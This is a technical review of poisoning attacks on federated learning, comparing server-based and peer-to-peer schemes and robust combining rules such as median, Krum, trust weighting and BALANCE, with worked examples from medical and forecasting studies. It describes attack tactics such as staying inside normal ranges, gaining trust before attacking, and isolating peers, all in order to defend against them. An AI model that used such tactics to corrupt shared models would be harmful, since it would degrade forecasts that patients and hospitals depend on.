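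The team connected the peers in a line, a ring or a bus. *Securing Intelligent Networks* (Manzoor, 2025), a doctoral thesis by one of the paper's co-authors, describes how clients share models in each arrangement. On the line, client 1 sends its model to client 2, which averages it with its own and passes the result to client 3, and so on to the end and back. On the ring, the last client passes the model to client 1. On the bus, a client broadcasts its model to all the others.

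Suppose every client on the line weights the incoming model and its own equally. After the first pass, client 1's share of the result is 1/2 at client 2, 1/4 at client 3 and 1/512 at client 10. With a server, its share would be 1/10 for every client. Clients 2 to 4 therefore receive more of the corrupted model than they would from a server, and clients 5 to 10 receive less. The tables list only client 1 as corrupted, so the results don't show what an attacker in the middle of the line could do.

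### The headline figures

The abstract reports errors of 6.07%, 18.49% and 10.19% with a server and 0.48%, 4.29% and 0.702% without one. All six figures are errors of client 1, the attacked client. The paper's tables give these values for it:

| Dataset | Server | Line | Ring | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE | 6.07% | 3.48% | 0.48% | 0.70% |
| PJME | 18.49% | 5.27% | 4.29% | 5.70% |
| COMED | 10.19% | 4.88% | 4.55% | 3.98% |

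The last headline figure, an error of 0.702%, is wrong because it comes from the bus on the first dataset. On the third dataset, the peer networks' errors range from 3.98% to 4.88%, so removing the server cut client 1's error by at most 61%, rather than the 93% the abstract implies.

The headline also combines the best results from different networks, although an operator would have to choose one network in advance. The paper's results section attributes the 0.48% and 4.29% to the ring, which matches the tables, but its discussion attributes all three headline figures to the line and recommends the line as the most robust.

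Even the 0.48% is doubtful. On the ring, client 2 was honest but had an error of 3.67% on the same dataset, the only one of the twelve results in which an honest client did worse than the attacked one. If the two entries were swapped by mistake, the ring would look much like the line, where client 1 had an error of 3.48% and client 2 had 0.66%, but the paper doesn't include enough information to check this.

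Client 1's error matters to a power company whose own records an intruder has altered, but it is a poor measure of the harm a malicious client does to the others. It is also hard to interpret. In the paper's scenario the intruder obtains client 1's test data as well as its training data, and the paper doesn't say whether the team tested client 1 on true or altered records. If the test records were altered, a low error would only mean that client 1 had learned the false pattern well.

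### How the honest clients fared

The same tables contain the errors of the nine honest clients, which are a better measure of how far the damage spread. Their averages are as follows, with the worst honest client in brackets:

| Dataset | Server | Line | Ring | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE | 0.59% (1.49%) | 0.13% (0.66%) | 0.57% (3.67%) | 0.26% (0.50%) |
| PJME | 0.91% (2.51%) | 0.13% (0.27%) | 0.57% (1.40%) | 0.33% (0.71%) |
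| COMED | 1.81% (3.95%) | 0.28% (1.31%) | 0.81% (2.65%) | 0.23% (0.58%) |

On average, the honest clients did better in every peer network than with a server, although the ring's advantage on the first dataset was negligible. So the corrections do not reverse the paper's conclusion. But most honest clients also did well with a server, where their average errors were below 2%.

The server's shared model had much larger errors of 10.24%, 15.28% and 8.63%, but these are not comparable with the peers' figures. The team tested the shared model on a mixture containing 10% of every client's data, whereas the peer tables contain only the clients' local models. Each local model had extra training on its own client's records, and presumably the team tested it on those records too. The gap between local and shared models is large even within the server-based results, where the honest clients' local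 models had an average error of 0.59% on the first dataset, compared with 10.24% for the shared model.

The paper's baseline has the same problem. Its error of 2.71% without an attack is for the shared model. Under attack, 26 of the 27 results for honest clients with a server are below 2.71%, as are 80 of the 81 with peers. The attack can hardly have improved the forecasts, so the baseline and the client figures must come from different tests.

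Some of the client figures are also suspiciously small. The lowest error on the line is 0.0044%, which is less than one megawatt at a demand of 15,000 megawatts. Clients that trained alone had an average error of about 3.1% in another experiment in the thesis, which used ten clients, data from the same grid operator, and the same kind of network and inputs. It is hard to see how a client in a federation under attack could do about 700 times better.

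The paper reports no run of the peer networks without an attack, so the effect of the attack cannot be separated from the effect of the network. Plain averaging can fail even without an attacker. In the same thesis experiment, averaging the models of ten uncorrupted clients with very different demand patterns gave an average error of 79.1%. That is close to the 78% error of MCGP's poisoned FedAvg model, so the error alone is not enough to tell whether a model was attacked.

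Distance from the attacker cannot explain why the honest clients did well on the bus, because a broadcast reaches every client in one step. If all ten clients broadcast in every round, the bus would be a fully connected network and would act like a server.

The number of exchanges may explain the difference. At least in the thesis's calculation of network traffic, only one client broadcasts in each round on the bus. For five clients, 20 rounds and a 10 KB model, the total is 800 KB on the bus and 2,000 KB with a server. If the ten-client study worked the same way, client 1 sent out its bad model in only three of the 30 rounds. The peers would then have been safer partly because they communicated less, and a server could offer the same protection by averaging less often.

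### Reversed parameters among five clients

The thesis repeats the comparison with five clients and a stronger attack. It does include runs without an attacker, and the average error was 0.076 kilowatt-hours with a server and in all three peer networks. Client 1 then multiplied its parameters by −1 before sending them, which is model poisoning. The errors under attack, in kilowatt-hours, were:

| Client | Server | Line | Ring | Bus |
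|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (malicious) | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The honest clients' errors were more than twice as large with a server as with peers. The corruption appears not to have harmed clients 3 and 4 in the peer networks.

This is better than would be expected from averaging alone. If a parameter's correct value is 1, a server that averages four values of 1 and one of −1 gets 0.6. On the line, client 2 averages −1 with its own value of 1 and gets 0. Client 3 then gets 0.5, client 4 gets 0.75 and client 5 gets 0.88. On the way back, if each client averages the returning model with the one it holds, client 4 ends at 0.81, client 3 at 0.66 and client 2 at 0.33. Client 2 should do worse on the line than with a server, but its measured error was about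 half as large.

Local training can repair a damaged model, but it would do so with a server as well. The difference in errors may arise because the server-based models were tested straight after averaging and the peers' models after local training. The thesis doesn't specify when in the round the errors were measured.

Its summary chart makes the size of the effect even less certain. The chart gives average errors under attack of 0.78 with a server, 0.71 on the bus, 0.69 on the ring and 0.31 on the line. All four averages are higher than the error of any single client in the detailed results, so they cannot describe the same runs. In the chart, the error on the bus is only 9% lower than with a server. Peers do better than a server in both sets of figures, but Manzoor also worked on the earlier study, so this is not an independent replication.

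### Fifty devices and a corrupted digit

Sabella and colleagues divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits among fifty devices. In the peer version, a few hubs had many links, most other devices had only one, and there was a single path between any two devices. In the server version, every device took part in every round. The team trained for up to 1,000 rounds and scored all devices on the same test images.

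The corruption affected nines. Using a generative model, the team blended images of nines with images of fours until they looked like fours, but kept the label "nine". A model trained on such images learns to call fours nines. In the most severe test, 90% of all nines were corrupted in this way, with two different placements:

- **Spread out:** the 45 best-connected devices had only corrupted nines, and the other five had only genuine ones.
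- **On one device:** the best-connected device held all the corrupted nines, and the other 49 shared the genuine ones, about twelve each.

The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's "four" labels that are correct with the share of actual fours that it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Corrupted nines | Digit | Server | Peers | Pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over 45 devices | 4 | 0.666 | 0.640 | 0.837 |
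| Spread over 45 devices | 9 | 0.790 | 0.758 | 0.831 |
| On one device | 4 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.837 |
| On one device | 9 | 0.929 | 0.886 | 0.831 |

Without corruption, all of these scores were between 0.976 and 0.992. The first two server scores are close to the 0.667 for fours and 0.8 for nines that a model would get if it mistook half of all fours for nines and made no other errors, assuming equal numbers of both digits. Accuracy over all ten digits fell by at most 10 percentage points, so a vote on overall accuracy would understate this damage too.

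The server was ahead in all four comparisons, and three of the gaps exceed the reported uncertainties. The exception is the score for fours when the corruption was spread out, where the gap was 0.026 and the peers' score had an uncertainty of ±0.034. The scores are labelled as final in the paper's table but described in its text as coming from the best-performing round. If the text is right, a model could have deteriorated after that round without the scores showing it.

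The paper reports that decentralised learning did better than its "centralized counterpart" when the bad data were on one device. "Centralized" here means pooled training, with no averaging of models, whereas in the load study "centralized federated learning" means that a server averages them. Both the peer and server schemes did better than pooled training when one device held the bad data, and worse when 45 devices did.

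The reason is probably the weight given to the bad models. Pooled training always includes nine corrupted nines for every genuine one. With a server and 45 corrupted devices, about 90% of the average comes from models that have never trained on a genuine nine. When all the bad images are on one device, it holds about 11% of the training data, so its model makes up about 11% of the average, and the other 49 devices each have at least a few genuine nines.

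Sabella and colleagues say they do not specifically address adversarial attacks, although they mention deliberate interference as a possible source of bad data. Because the affected devices train normally, the results are more informative about a faulty hospital or simple data poisoning than about a hospital that edits its parameters.

### Why the results differ

The most important difference between the experiments is whether clients needed one another. In the load study, each client had thousands of hourly readings and could learn to forecast its own demand alone, and the team scored these local models. Such a client loses little by receiving fewer models from others, and under attack it gains because it receives less bad information. In the digit study with spread-out corruption, 45 devices had no genuine nines and could learn what a nine looks like only from the five devices that had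 them. Weaker communication cut the 45 off from that information.

Patients with glucose sensors include both kinds of client. Someone with months of readings resembles a client in the load study and can retrain whatever model arrives. A newly diagnosed patient resembles a device without nines and depends on the shared model. The load study's most relevant figures for that patient are the shared model's errors, which range from 8.63% to 15.28%. The study has no equivalent figures for peers.

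The position of the bad data also favoured peers in the load study and the server in the other experiment. The attacked client in the load study was at one end of the line, where damage is best contained, as in the earlier ten-device example. Sabella and colleagues put the corruption on the best-connected devices, and when they spread it out, the five clean devices were the least connected. They found that having at least one clean neighbour raised a device's score above the network's average. With a server, position makes no difference, and each clean device contributes a fiftieth of everyone's model.

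The number of corrupted clients explains much of the variation within the digit study but not the disagreement between the studies. The load study's attacker was one of ten clients, so it had a tenth of the weight in the average if the clients had equal amounts of data. In the digit study, the single corrupted device among fifty had nearly the same weight, 11%, because of the extra images it held. Yet peers did better in one of these cases and the server did better in the other.

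The two experiments differed in how much weight the bad client had among its neighbours. The digit study's peers weight each model by the size of its dataset, and the corrupted hub had about six times as much data as any other device. A device linked only to the hub therefore gives the hub's model about 86% of the weight in its average. Sabella and colleagues attribute the peers' robustness to averaging, which they say stops any single device from having a disproportionate influence, but this is untrue for the hub's immediate neighbours. Equal weights, which GluADFL uses, would lower the hub's share to a half at a device linked only to the hub.

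Even with a server, the number of malicious clients can be a poor guide to whether an attack will succeed. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), malicious clients relabelled images of circles as donuts. The attack worked when 30% of the clients were malicious, because they happened to hold 64% of the circle images. It failed with a different group that made up half of the clients and half of the weight in the average but held a smaller share of the circles. A backdoor attack in the same study, by contrast, became steadily more successful as the malicious share grew. To assess the risk of a targeted attack on low glucose readings, a federation would therefore need to know which hospitals supply most of those readings.

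Training length could also have affected which scheme did better. When one device held most of the nines, all of them corrupted, the peers learned faster at first, but the server later overtook them. Stopping early would have shown an advantage for peers, as in the load study. The load study's final figures don't show whether its 30 rounds were too few. The rounds also differ between the experiments, since one round on the line carries a model past all ten clients and back, while one round in the digit network carries it across a single link.

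### Attackers who choose their position

Neither experiment tested attackers who choose their positions to do the most damage. *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) compares several ways of placing malicious participants in simulated networks. In most networks, the most damaging method balanced good connections against distance between the attackers, rather than simply using the best-connected points. It improved the attack by 14.5% to 46.2%, and by far more in some cases. This fits the digit study's finding that corruption does more harm when it is spread out, although the two studies tested different kinds of corruption.

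The theoretical paper *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) argues that when participants' data differ, the robustness of averaging to false labels does not depend on the shape of the network. This need not contradict the simulations, because a theoretical guarantee can be the same for every network while the damage from a particular attack varies greatly. The placement study also examines model poisoning, not false labels.

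Averaging results over all clients can also hide attacks that are possible only among peers. Raynal and colleagues describe a "sandtrap" attack, which cancels what a victim's other neighbours send, so that the victim learns only from its own data. Everyone else receives a harmless model and continues almost as if the victim had left. A server would prevent this attack by sending the same shared model to everybody. Such isolation might barely show on the load clients' local data, but it would leave a patient whose glucose sensor is new with almost no model.

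### The missing medical comparison

A limited search found no medical experiment from 2025 or 2026 that changed only the server. Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, tested a peer-to-peer defence on medical images, but they compared it mainly with ledger-based schemes that also screen updates. As reference points for accuracy, they included three alternatives to plain averaging, each with access to all the updates, as a server would have. That comparison changes both the combining rule and the amount of information available. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* likewise changes two things at once, because it introduces screening together with its ledgers.

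The simulated hospitals in the MCGP experiment would be enough for a direct test. It would compare a server with peers, each with and without the fake hospital, in four runs that all use plain averaging. The hospitals should exchange models equally often in all four runs, and the researchers should test every model at the same point in the round. For each run, they should report the error of every honest hospital's local model on its own patients and the error of the model that would go to patients who belong to no hospital.

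## Keeping the server and replacing the average

A server can withstand a hospital with useless data if it combines the hospitals' updates using a more robust rule than averaging. In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) trained an imaging model across four hospitals and replaced one hospital's data with noise. The averaged model became useless in the worst cases, while a model built from the median of the updates usually stayed close to its normal accuracy. This method kept the server and didn't need a blockchain or a vote. The glucose experiment didn't make a comparison of this kind.

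However, robust rules can discard updates from honest hospitals with unusual patients, and they can miss subtle attacks. Most also require the server to see each hospital's update, which conflicts with encryption designed to hide it.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The proof that one client can control an average does not apply to rules that first sort or compare the updates.

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the hospitals' values for each parameter and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two if the number of hospitals is even. For the trimmed mean, the server discards a fixed number of values from each end of the sorted list and averages the rest.

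Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in the same paper as the proof, compares whole updates. If at most $f$ of the $n$ hospitals are malicious, the update $V_i$ gets the score

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $V_i$. The update with the lowest score becomes the new model. Krum needs more than $2f+2$ hospitals, which means at least five if one may be malicious.

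Suppose five honest hospitals send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.4 for some parameter, and a malicious sixth sends −23. The five honest hospitals' values average 1.0.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (5 − 23)/6 | −3 |
| Median | (0.9 + 1.0)/2 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | (0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0)/4 | 0.90 |
| Krum with $f = 1$ | lowest score | 0.9 |

In this example, Krum scores each update by adding up its squared distances to the three nearest other updates. The update 0.9 scores 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.06, compared with 0.10 for each update of 1.0 and about 1,709 for −23.

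None of the three robust results would change if the malicious hospital sent −10²⁰ instead. Whatever it sends, the median stays between 0.95 and 1.0, and the trimmed mean between 0.90 and 1.075. But three malicious hospitals out of six could set the median to any value, because one of their values would be in the middle pair.

The median and the trimmed mean usually ignore sample counts, so they have the same benefits and drawbacks as an average with equal weights. Krum discards five of the six updates in every round, so it might lose much of the modest gain that training together brought in the glucose experiment. A variant called multi-Krum averages several of the best-scoring updates.

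Grama, Musat and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Aggregation for Adaptive Privacy Preserving Federated Learning in Healthcare*, tested the median and multi-Krum early on, in a simulated federation of ten clients that predicted the onset of diabetes. The Krum formula they print adds up the distances to all the other updates, which is less safe than adding up only the distances to the nearest ones. It always selects the update closest to the plain average, which malicious hospitals can exploit. If two of them join the five honest hospitals above and send −35 and −5, the average of all seven values is −5, so the formula selects −5, whereas the original Krum would still select 0.9.

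### From MRI to CT across four centres

Radiotherapy planners calculate doses from CT scans because CT, unlike MRI, measures how strongly each part of the body weakens X-rays. Raggio and colleagues' model predicts a CT scan from an MRI scan, which would spare the patient the radiation of a real CT and avoid errors in aligning the two scans. The model predicts a value for each point in the body in Hounsfield units (HU), where air is −1,000 and water is 0. Most soft tissue lies within about 100 HU of water, while dense bone can exceed 1,000. Like a glucose forecast, each prediction is a continuous value that can be wrong by a little or a lot.

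The team used scans of 102 patients from five centres. Centres A, B, C and D had 15, 14, 21 and 29 patients and trained the model together, with all four taking part in each of 20 rounds. The team used the 23 patients from centre E only to test the model on a centre that had not trained it. Both versions used FedProx for training and differed only in whether the server averaged the updates or took their median.

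The attack was data poisoning at one centre at a time. The team blended each of its MRI and CT scans $x$ with random noise $n$:

$$x_{\text{poisoned}} = (1-\gamma)\,x + \gamma\,n$$

The noise had the same mean and standard deviation as the scan, so a check on those two figures would not have detected it. With $\gamma = 1$, nothing of the scan remained. The table gives the mean absolute error at each centre in that case, in HU, with FedAvg first and the median second:

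| Centre with noise only | A | B | C | D | E (outside) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 / 89 | 119 / 109 | 95 / 98 | 69 / 74 | 107 / 109 |
| A (15 patients) | – | 208 / 124 | 215 / 104 | 211 / 92 | 192 / 115 |
| B (14 patients) | 183 / 93 | – | 236 / 105 | 249 / 82 | 223 / 111 |
| C (21 patients) | 504 / 89 | 842 / 118 | – | 683 / 99 | 624 / 124 |
| D (29 patients) | 765 / 85 | 790 / 123 | 740 / 127 | – | 787 / 131 |

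An error of 700 HU is most of the difference between water and air. When C or D had only noise, the averaged model's images lost all anatomical structure.

Raggio and colleagues attribute the greater harm from poisoning C and D to their larger datasets. FedAvg gives more weight to centres with more samples, but size alone may not explain the difference. C had only six more patients than A, yet poisoning it raised the average error at the other training centres to 676 HU, compared with 211 HU for A. A and B also used stronger MRI scanners than C. Poisoning different amounts of data at the same centre would separate the effect of size from such differences. The paper describes the damage from C as the most severe. C did produce the single worst result, but poisoning D caused a higher average error, at 765 HU.

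With D poisoned, the median cut every centre's error by more than 80%, and A did about as well as without an attack. C's error was still 127 HU, compared with 98 HU without an attack. Part of this gap may come from losing the real scans from D, which had over a third of the training centres' patients. The study has no run without D, so it cannot show how much of the remaining error the noise caused.

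Using the median did little harm to accuracy when every centre was honest. Error rose by 5 HU at D, the largest centre, and fell by 10 HU at B, the smallest, which is consistent with a rule that gives them equal influence. Differences of this size are uncertain, however, because A and B each had only about three test patients. Centre E's results are more reliable. With the median, its error was 109 HU without an attack and 111 to 131 HU under the strongest attack. The increase was statistically significant except when B was the poisoned centre.

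### Weaker noise in the scans

The next table gives the average error at the three honest training centres when the poisoned scans kept part of their content:

| Poisoned centre | FedAvg, no attack | FedAvg, 10% noise | FedAvg, 50% noise | Median, no attack | Median, 10% noise | Median, 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 96 | 113 | 94 | 96 | 98 |
| B | 84 | 86 | 92 | 87 | 86 | 85 |
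| C | 92 | 102 | 149 | 91 | 90 | 93 |
| D | 100 | 109 | 199 | 99 | 98 | 96 |

With 50% noise, the median was better than FedAvg in every case. With 10%, it helped when the noise was at C or D but made no difference when it was at A or B. Raggio and colleagues suggest that noise at this level may be indistinguishable from ordinary differences between scanners, and they warn that such small distortions could pass routine quality checks and affect radiation doses. The average errors are less worrying, since 10% noise at A or B raised FedAvg's error by only about 2 HU, so the median had little to correct.

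The experiment is good evidence that a server can prevent a collapse by changing its combining rule. It didn't test a hospital that edits its parameters or targets particular patients. It also had only one bad centre at a time, and two bad centres out of four could have corrupted the median. The team could not use Krum with so few centres.

### Weighting hospitals by trust

The median uses only the current round's updates, so a hospital's past behaviour makes no difference. Badidi and Elharrouss, in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Federated Aggregation for Privacy-Aware Multicentric Healthcare AI*, propose a weighted average in which the weights depend on behaviour. Each hospital $i$ gets the weight

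$$\lambda_i \propto g_i \, \tau_i \, n_i$$

where $n_i$ is its number of samples, $\tau_i$ its trust score and $g_i$ a factor based only on its current update. The trust score has three parts:

- 65% depends on how well the direction of the update agrees with the median of all the updates.
- 20% depends on how stable the size of the hospital's updates is from round to round.
- 15% depends on how closely the mix of labels it reports matches a common reference.

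The server averages the trust score over time. The factor $g_i$ is $0.1 + 0.9q_i$, where the direction score $q_i$ ranges from 0, when an update points in the opposite direction to the median, to 1, when it points in exactly the same direction.

Suppose six hospitals have equal amounts of data. Five have a direction score of 0.9, and the sixth, which is malicious, has 0.1. All six score perfectly on size and labels, which is easy for the malicious hospital because it reports its own labels. Each honest hospital has a trust of 0.935 and a factor of 0.91, which multiply to 0.85. The malicious hospital has a trust of 0.415 and a factor of 0.19, which multiply to 0.08. If these scores stay the same, the malicious hospital's weight settles at about 1.8%, compared with 16.7% in FedAvg.

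No hospital's weight falls to zero, so an honest one can recover from a bad round, but a large enough update could still ruin the average. The direction score ignores size, and the stability score compares each hospital only with itself, so a hospital that always sends enormous updates looks stable. The scheme therefore also limits the size of updates. In a test with 20% malicious clients, removing this limit lowered accuracy from 36.0% to 29.9%, the largest drop from removing any one component.

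Despite its title, the paper contains no tests on health data. Badidi and Elharrouss used small photographs and text by Shakespeare, divided among 100 simulated sites, ten of which took part in each round. The malicious sites reversed their updates and multiplied them by five. Accuracy was as follows:

| Task and malicious share | FedAvg | Median | Trust weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, none | 38.9% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
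| Photographs, 30% | 5.4% | 30.0% | 33.4% |
| Text, none | 27.4% | 24.3% | 27.2% |
| Text, 30% | 8.9% | 21.6% | 20.7% |

All the accuracies are low because the model was very simple. Trust weighting did about as well as the median under heavy attack, and on text it avoided the 3-point loss that the median caused when all sites were honest. The trust scores separated honest from malicious sites poorly. On the photographs with 30% malicious sites, honest sites ended with an average trust of 0.64 and malicious ones with 0.54.

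### A rule designed for forecasts

Nguyen, An and colleagues (2024), in *LOGSAFE*, screen forecasting models by what they predict instead of comparing their parameters. Each round of their method goes like this:

1. The server runs every client's model on a small set of clean data.
2. For each model, it finds the tightest upper and lower limits that contain the forecasts at each future step.
3. It groups clients with similar limits, averages the limits within each group and takes the median over the groups.
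4. It scores each client by how often its forecasts stay within these common limits, averaged over all rounds so far.
5. It drops clients that score below a chosen fraction of the best score and combines the remaining updates.

A glucose model trained on random numbers around zero would probably fail this test at once, because its forecasts would be far below the other models'.

One of the two test datasets contained hourly highway traffic from 15 American states, divided among 100 clients. The model forecast the next 24 hours from the previous five days. In the basic targeted attack, malicious clients moved some of the training values to the opposite extreme. The mean squared error was 0.0014 with LOGSAFE, 0.0257 with Krum and 0.0126 with the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates). LOGSAFE's root mean squared error was therefore a third of the geometric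 median's.

That is a large improvement, but the largest reduction in error compared with the second-best method in the paper's table is about 90%, not the 93.27% claimed in the abstract. On the other dataset, from mobile-phone base stations, the reduction was only about 21%. The geometric median was also nearly as good as LOGSAFE on the highway data when malicious clients sent random parameters and every client took part, with a mean squared error of 0.0027 compared with 0.0021.

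Checking only forecasts is not enough, because a hospital whose own forecasts are perfect can still spoil the average, as in the earlier two-layer example. A server could address this by also applying a rule such as the median to the parameters of the clients that pass the forecast check.

### Honest hospitals that look malicious

In the example with six hospitals, the honest value of 1.4 might come from a children's hospital. The median would be 0.95 whether that hospital sent 1.4 or 14, so the result does not reflect how different its patients are. Rules that exclude whole hospitals can discard an honest hospital's contribution entirely. In a heart-disease test with five simulated clients, Grama and colleagues found that an adaptive rule blocked the two malicious clients and also an honest one. They report that the final model still converged, but they do not report how well it worked for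 the blocked honest client's patients.

The problem may be worse in forecasting. Nguyen and colleagues argue that models trained on the same image classes tend to become similar, while honest clients with time series often have their own patterns. A poisoned update can then be closer to some honest updates than those honest updates are to one another. Glucose records probably also differ in this way, since patients eat, sleep and inject insulin at different times. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* also warns that differences between hospitals' patients and practices make attackers harder to detect.

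The server can reduce a suspicious hospital's weight without excluding it, as in the trust scheme, or it can search for honest outliers. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, starting from a few clients known to be honest. The server reduces each update to the two dimensions in which the updates differ most, then groups updates that lie close together. A second model generates artificial points around the edge of the honest group. Through these points, an update just outside the group can join it, while more distant updates stay out.

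The method needs at least two clients that the server already trusts. A group of six hospitals might have two, but a children's hospital far from the others could still be left out. That hospital could protect its own patients by training the shared model further on its own data, although the other hospitals would then learn nothing from its cases.

### Attacks within the normal range

A malicious hospital gains nothing from sending extreme values when the server uses the median. In the same example, sending 0.7 lowers the median to 0.95, just as sending −23 does, and an honest hospital also sent 0.7. The change is small, but the attacker can repeat it for every parameter in every round. *EnCAgg* describes attacks that exploit this by staying within a limited distance of honest updates, copying the direction of those updates, or changing only the most influential parameters.

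Attackers can also behave well for a while to gain trust. Suppose the malicious hospital in the trust example sends honest updates for many rounds and then a bad one. Because the scheme counts past behaviour and adjusts weights gradually, the hospital would have about 7% of the weight in that round's average. That is almost four times its weight if it attacks constantly, but less than half its weight under FedAvg.

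The main counterargument is that attackers who stay within the normal range also do less harm. Nguyen and colleagues tested attackers who knew how LOGSAFE worked and kept their forecasts within its limits. With 30% of clients malicious, LOGSAFE's mean squared error rose from 0.0011 to 0.0023, still below the geometric median's 0.0037 under an ordinary attack. The small effect of 10% noise on the CT models is consistent with this.

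This reply is weaker for attacks on particular patients. Limits on forecasts would not catch a healthy forecast for someone about to have a low reading, because the forecast itself is a normal value. The server would need true values and a separate error for low readings, just as a careful vote would.

### Hiding updates from the server

Secure aggregation encrypts updates so that a server can compute their total without access to any single one. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 0.9, 1.0 and −23. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which the first hospital adds to its update and the second subtracts. If the secrets are 50 for A and B, −20 for A and C, and 30 for B and C, the server receives 30.9, −19 and −33. These still add up to the true total of −21.1, but none of them reveals a hospital's value. The server can calculate the average, −7.03, but it cannot find the median or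 identify C as the source of the problem.

Hospitals have good reason to want this protection. Raggio and colleagues tested whether a server operator who already had a patient's scans could tell whether a particular centre had trained on them. Without encryption, the attack had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. In a federation for diabetes, such an attack could reveal that someone has the disease. Secure aggregation lowered the scores to between 0.23 and 0.56 with no loss of image quality. Raggio and colleagues call this near-random, but an attacker could turn a score of 0.23 into 0.77 by reversing every answer. With so few patients, the low score could also be due to chance.

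The paper recommends secure aggregation and the median as complementary defences, but the team tested them separately. Hospitals cannot simply use both together, because secure aggregation shows the server only the total of their updates, and the server cannot calculate an ordinary median from a total.

The geometric median is a partial solution, because a server can approximate it through a series of weighted averages. In each step, every hospital measures how far its update is from the current estimate and gives it less weight the further away it is. Secure aggregation can hide the separate updates in every step. The defence works only if hospitals calculate their weights honestly, which a malicious one may not do. ShieldFL instead compares the directions of updates while they are still encrypted. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*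 lists it among existing defences and credits it with accuracy improvements of 30% to 80%.

Hospitals could instead add noise for privacy and leave the updates visible. Ma, Yang and Jiao (2025) do this for forecasts of mobile-network traffic in *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning*. Each client adds noise to its training data, and a penalty limits each client to pushing a shared parameter up or down by a fixed step, however extreme the client's own value. They report better results than existing methods on three real datasets, but acknowledge that more noise reduces accuracy. Noise can also interfere with screening. In Grama and colleagues' heart-disease test, training with multi-Krum failed to produce an accurate model once the clients added privacy noise, even though none was malicious.

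Secure aggregation leaves the finished average visible, so a server could still test it and reject a ruined model, but it couldn't identify the hospital responsible. To limit the damage without rejecting the whole round, the server could securely add up the hospitals' updates in pairs and take the median of the pairs' averages. In the six-hospital example, the pairs 0.7 and 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and 1.4 and −23 have averages of 0.8, 1.0 and −10.8. Their median is 0.8, which is less accurate than the ordinary median of 0.95 but far better than the overall average of −3. This would protect privacy less, because each hospital's update would be combined with only one other.

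## Peer-to-peer schemes that screen their neighbours

Clients without a server can screen updates by comparing each neighbour's model with their own. In tests on images, one such rule protected honest clients well, even when most of their neighbours were malicious. However, it relies on each client having good data of its own, which a newly diagnosed patient lacks. SwarmShield, a related defence tested on medical data, gave uneven results and appears to have made two of the four attacks on heart recordings much more damaging.

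### Judging a neighbour's model

Each client has a reference that a server usually lacks, namely a model trained on its own data. ClippedGossip, which He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022) present in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, uses this reference to limit how far any neighbour can move the client:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_j W_{ij}\,\bigl(x_i + \text{clip}(x_j - x_i,\ \tau)\bigr)$$

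Here $x_i$ is the client's own model, $x_j$ is a neighbour's model and $W_{ij}$ is that neighbour's weight in the average. If a neighbour's model is further than $\tau$ from the client's own, the client moves it to distance $\tau$ before averaging.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes BALANCE, a rule that discards models altogether if they are too far from the client's own. A third rule, UBAR, by Guo and colleagues, adds a test on local data. The client selects the models nearest to its own, then keeps only those with a lower error than its own model on its local samples.

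Suppose that the six hospitals from the median example exchange models directly. The honest ones have 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.4, where 1.4 belongs to the children's hospital, and the malicious one sends −23. Two of the hospitals would end the round with these values:

| Rule | A hospital at 1.0 | The children's hospital at 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −3 | −3 |
| Clipping at a distance of 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.23 |
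| BALANCE, first round | 0.93 | 1.20 |
| BALANCE, last round | 0.98 | 1.40 |

A server that took the median would give every hospital 0.95. With peer screening, the children's hospital keeps a model that fits its own patients more closely. But under BALANCE, the hospitals at 1.0 discard that model, so they learn nothing from its cases.

### BALANCE step by step

In round $t$ of $T$, client $i$ does the following:

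1. It trains its model on its own data, sends the result $w_i$ to its neighbours and receives their models.
2. It measures the distance between each received model $w_j$ and its own, over all parameters together.
3. It accepts $w_j$ if $\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert \le \gamma\, e^{-\kappa t/T}\, \lVert w_i \rVert$.
4. It averages the accepted models.
5. It combines that average with its own model, giving its own model a weight of $\alpha$.

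Fang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.3, $\kappa$ to 1 and $\alpha$ to a half. With these settings, the limit falls from 30% of the size of the client's own model at the start to 11% at the end. It tightens because honest models should become more alike. In the first round of the example, a hospital at 1.0 accepts 0.7, 0.9 and the other 1.0. These average 0.87, so it ends the round at 0.93. By the last round it accepts only 0.9 and 1.0, and the children's hospital accepts nobody. The printed formula would divide by zero for the children's hospital, so the table assumes it keeps its own model.

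The paper proves a guarantee for loss functions $F$ with a single lowest value $F^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}[F(w_i^T)] - F^* \le (1-\mu\eta)^T\,(F(w_i^0) - F^*) + \frac{2L\eta\sigma^2}{\mu} + \frac{2\gamma\rho\psi(1-\alpha)}{\mu\eta}$$

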